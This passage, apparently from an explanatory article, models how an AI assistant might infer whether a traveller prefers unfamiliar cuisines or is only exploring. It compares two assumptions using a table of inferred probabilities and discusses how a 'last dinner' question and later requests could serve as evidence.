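Either version could now ask, "If tonight were your last dinner of the trip, what would you choose?" Both treat the answer as a choice with no information bonus and a noise of 4. The table shows what they conclude if the traveller says Italian.

| What the assistant infers about unfamiliar food | Assumes no exploration | Allows for exploration |
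|---|---|---|
| Average advantage over Italian, after three requests | +5.7 points | +2.9 points |
| Chance that the traveller expects to like it more | 88% | 62% |
| Average advantage, after the answer "Italian" | +3.8 points | −0.5 points |
| Chance that the traveller expects to like it more | 70% | 32% |

The first version treats most of the conflict between the requests and the answer as error, and still infers that the traveller prefers unfamiliar food. The second can explain both through the traveller's wish to explore while there was time to use what they learned. If the traveller had instead chosen an unfamiliar cuisine for the last dinner, the second version's estimate would have risen from 2.9 points to 4.7.

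An assistant that didn't know which assumption was right could start by giving each a probability of 50 per cent. The three requests would raise the probability of exploration only to 62 per cent. The answer "Italian" to a well-chosen question would raise it to 73 per cent, which still leaves considerable doubt.

The laboratory evidence supports part of this reasoning. In slot-machine games, many people favour the less familiar option more when they have more choices left. The reasoning also assumes that travellers' restaurant requests follow the same pattern, and the 8-point bonus is a guess. None of the language-model tests described here covers an assistant that saves a preference after one request.

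The question about the last dinner also has weaknesses. The traveller has to imagine the situation, and someone who values new experiences for their own sake might choose an unfamiliar cuisine even then. The request to the assistant also doesn't show what the traveller ate, since they may have looked at the Georgian menu and chosen pizza instead.

As with the eel, later requests would be better evidence. If the traveller eats at the Georgian restaurant and then chooses it again over an equally promising cuisine they haven't tried, they probably like Georgian food. Until then, the assistant could save only that the traveller asked for a Georgian restaurant in the first week of a three-month trip and had never eaten Georgian food.
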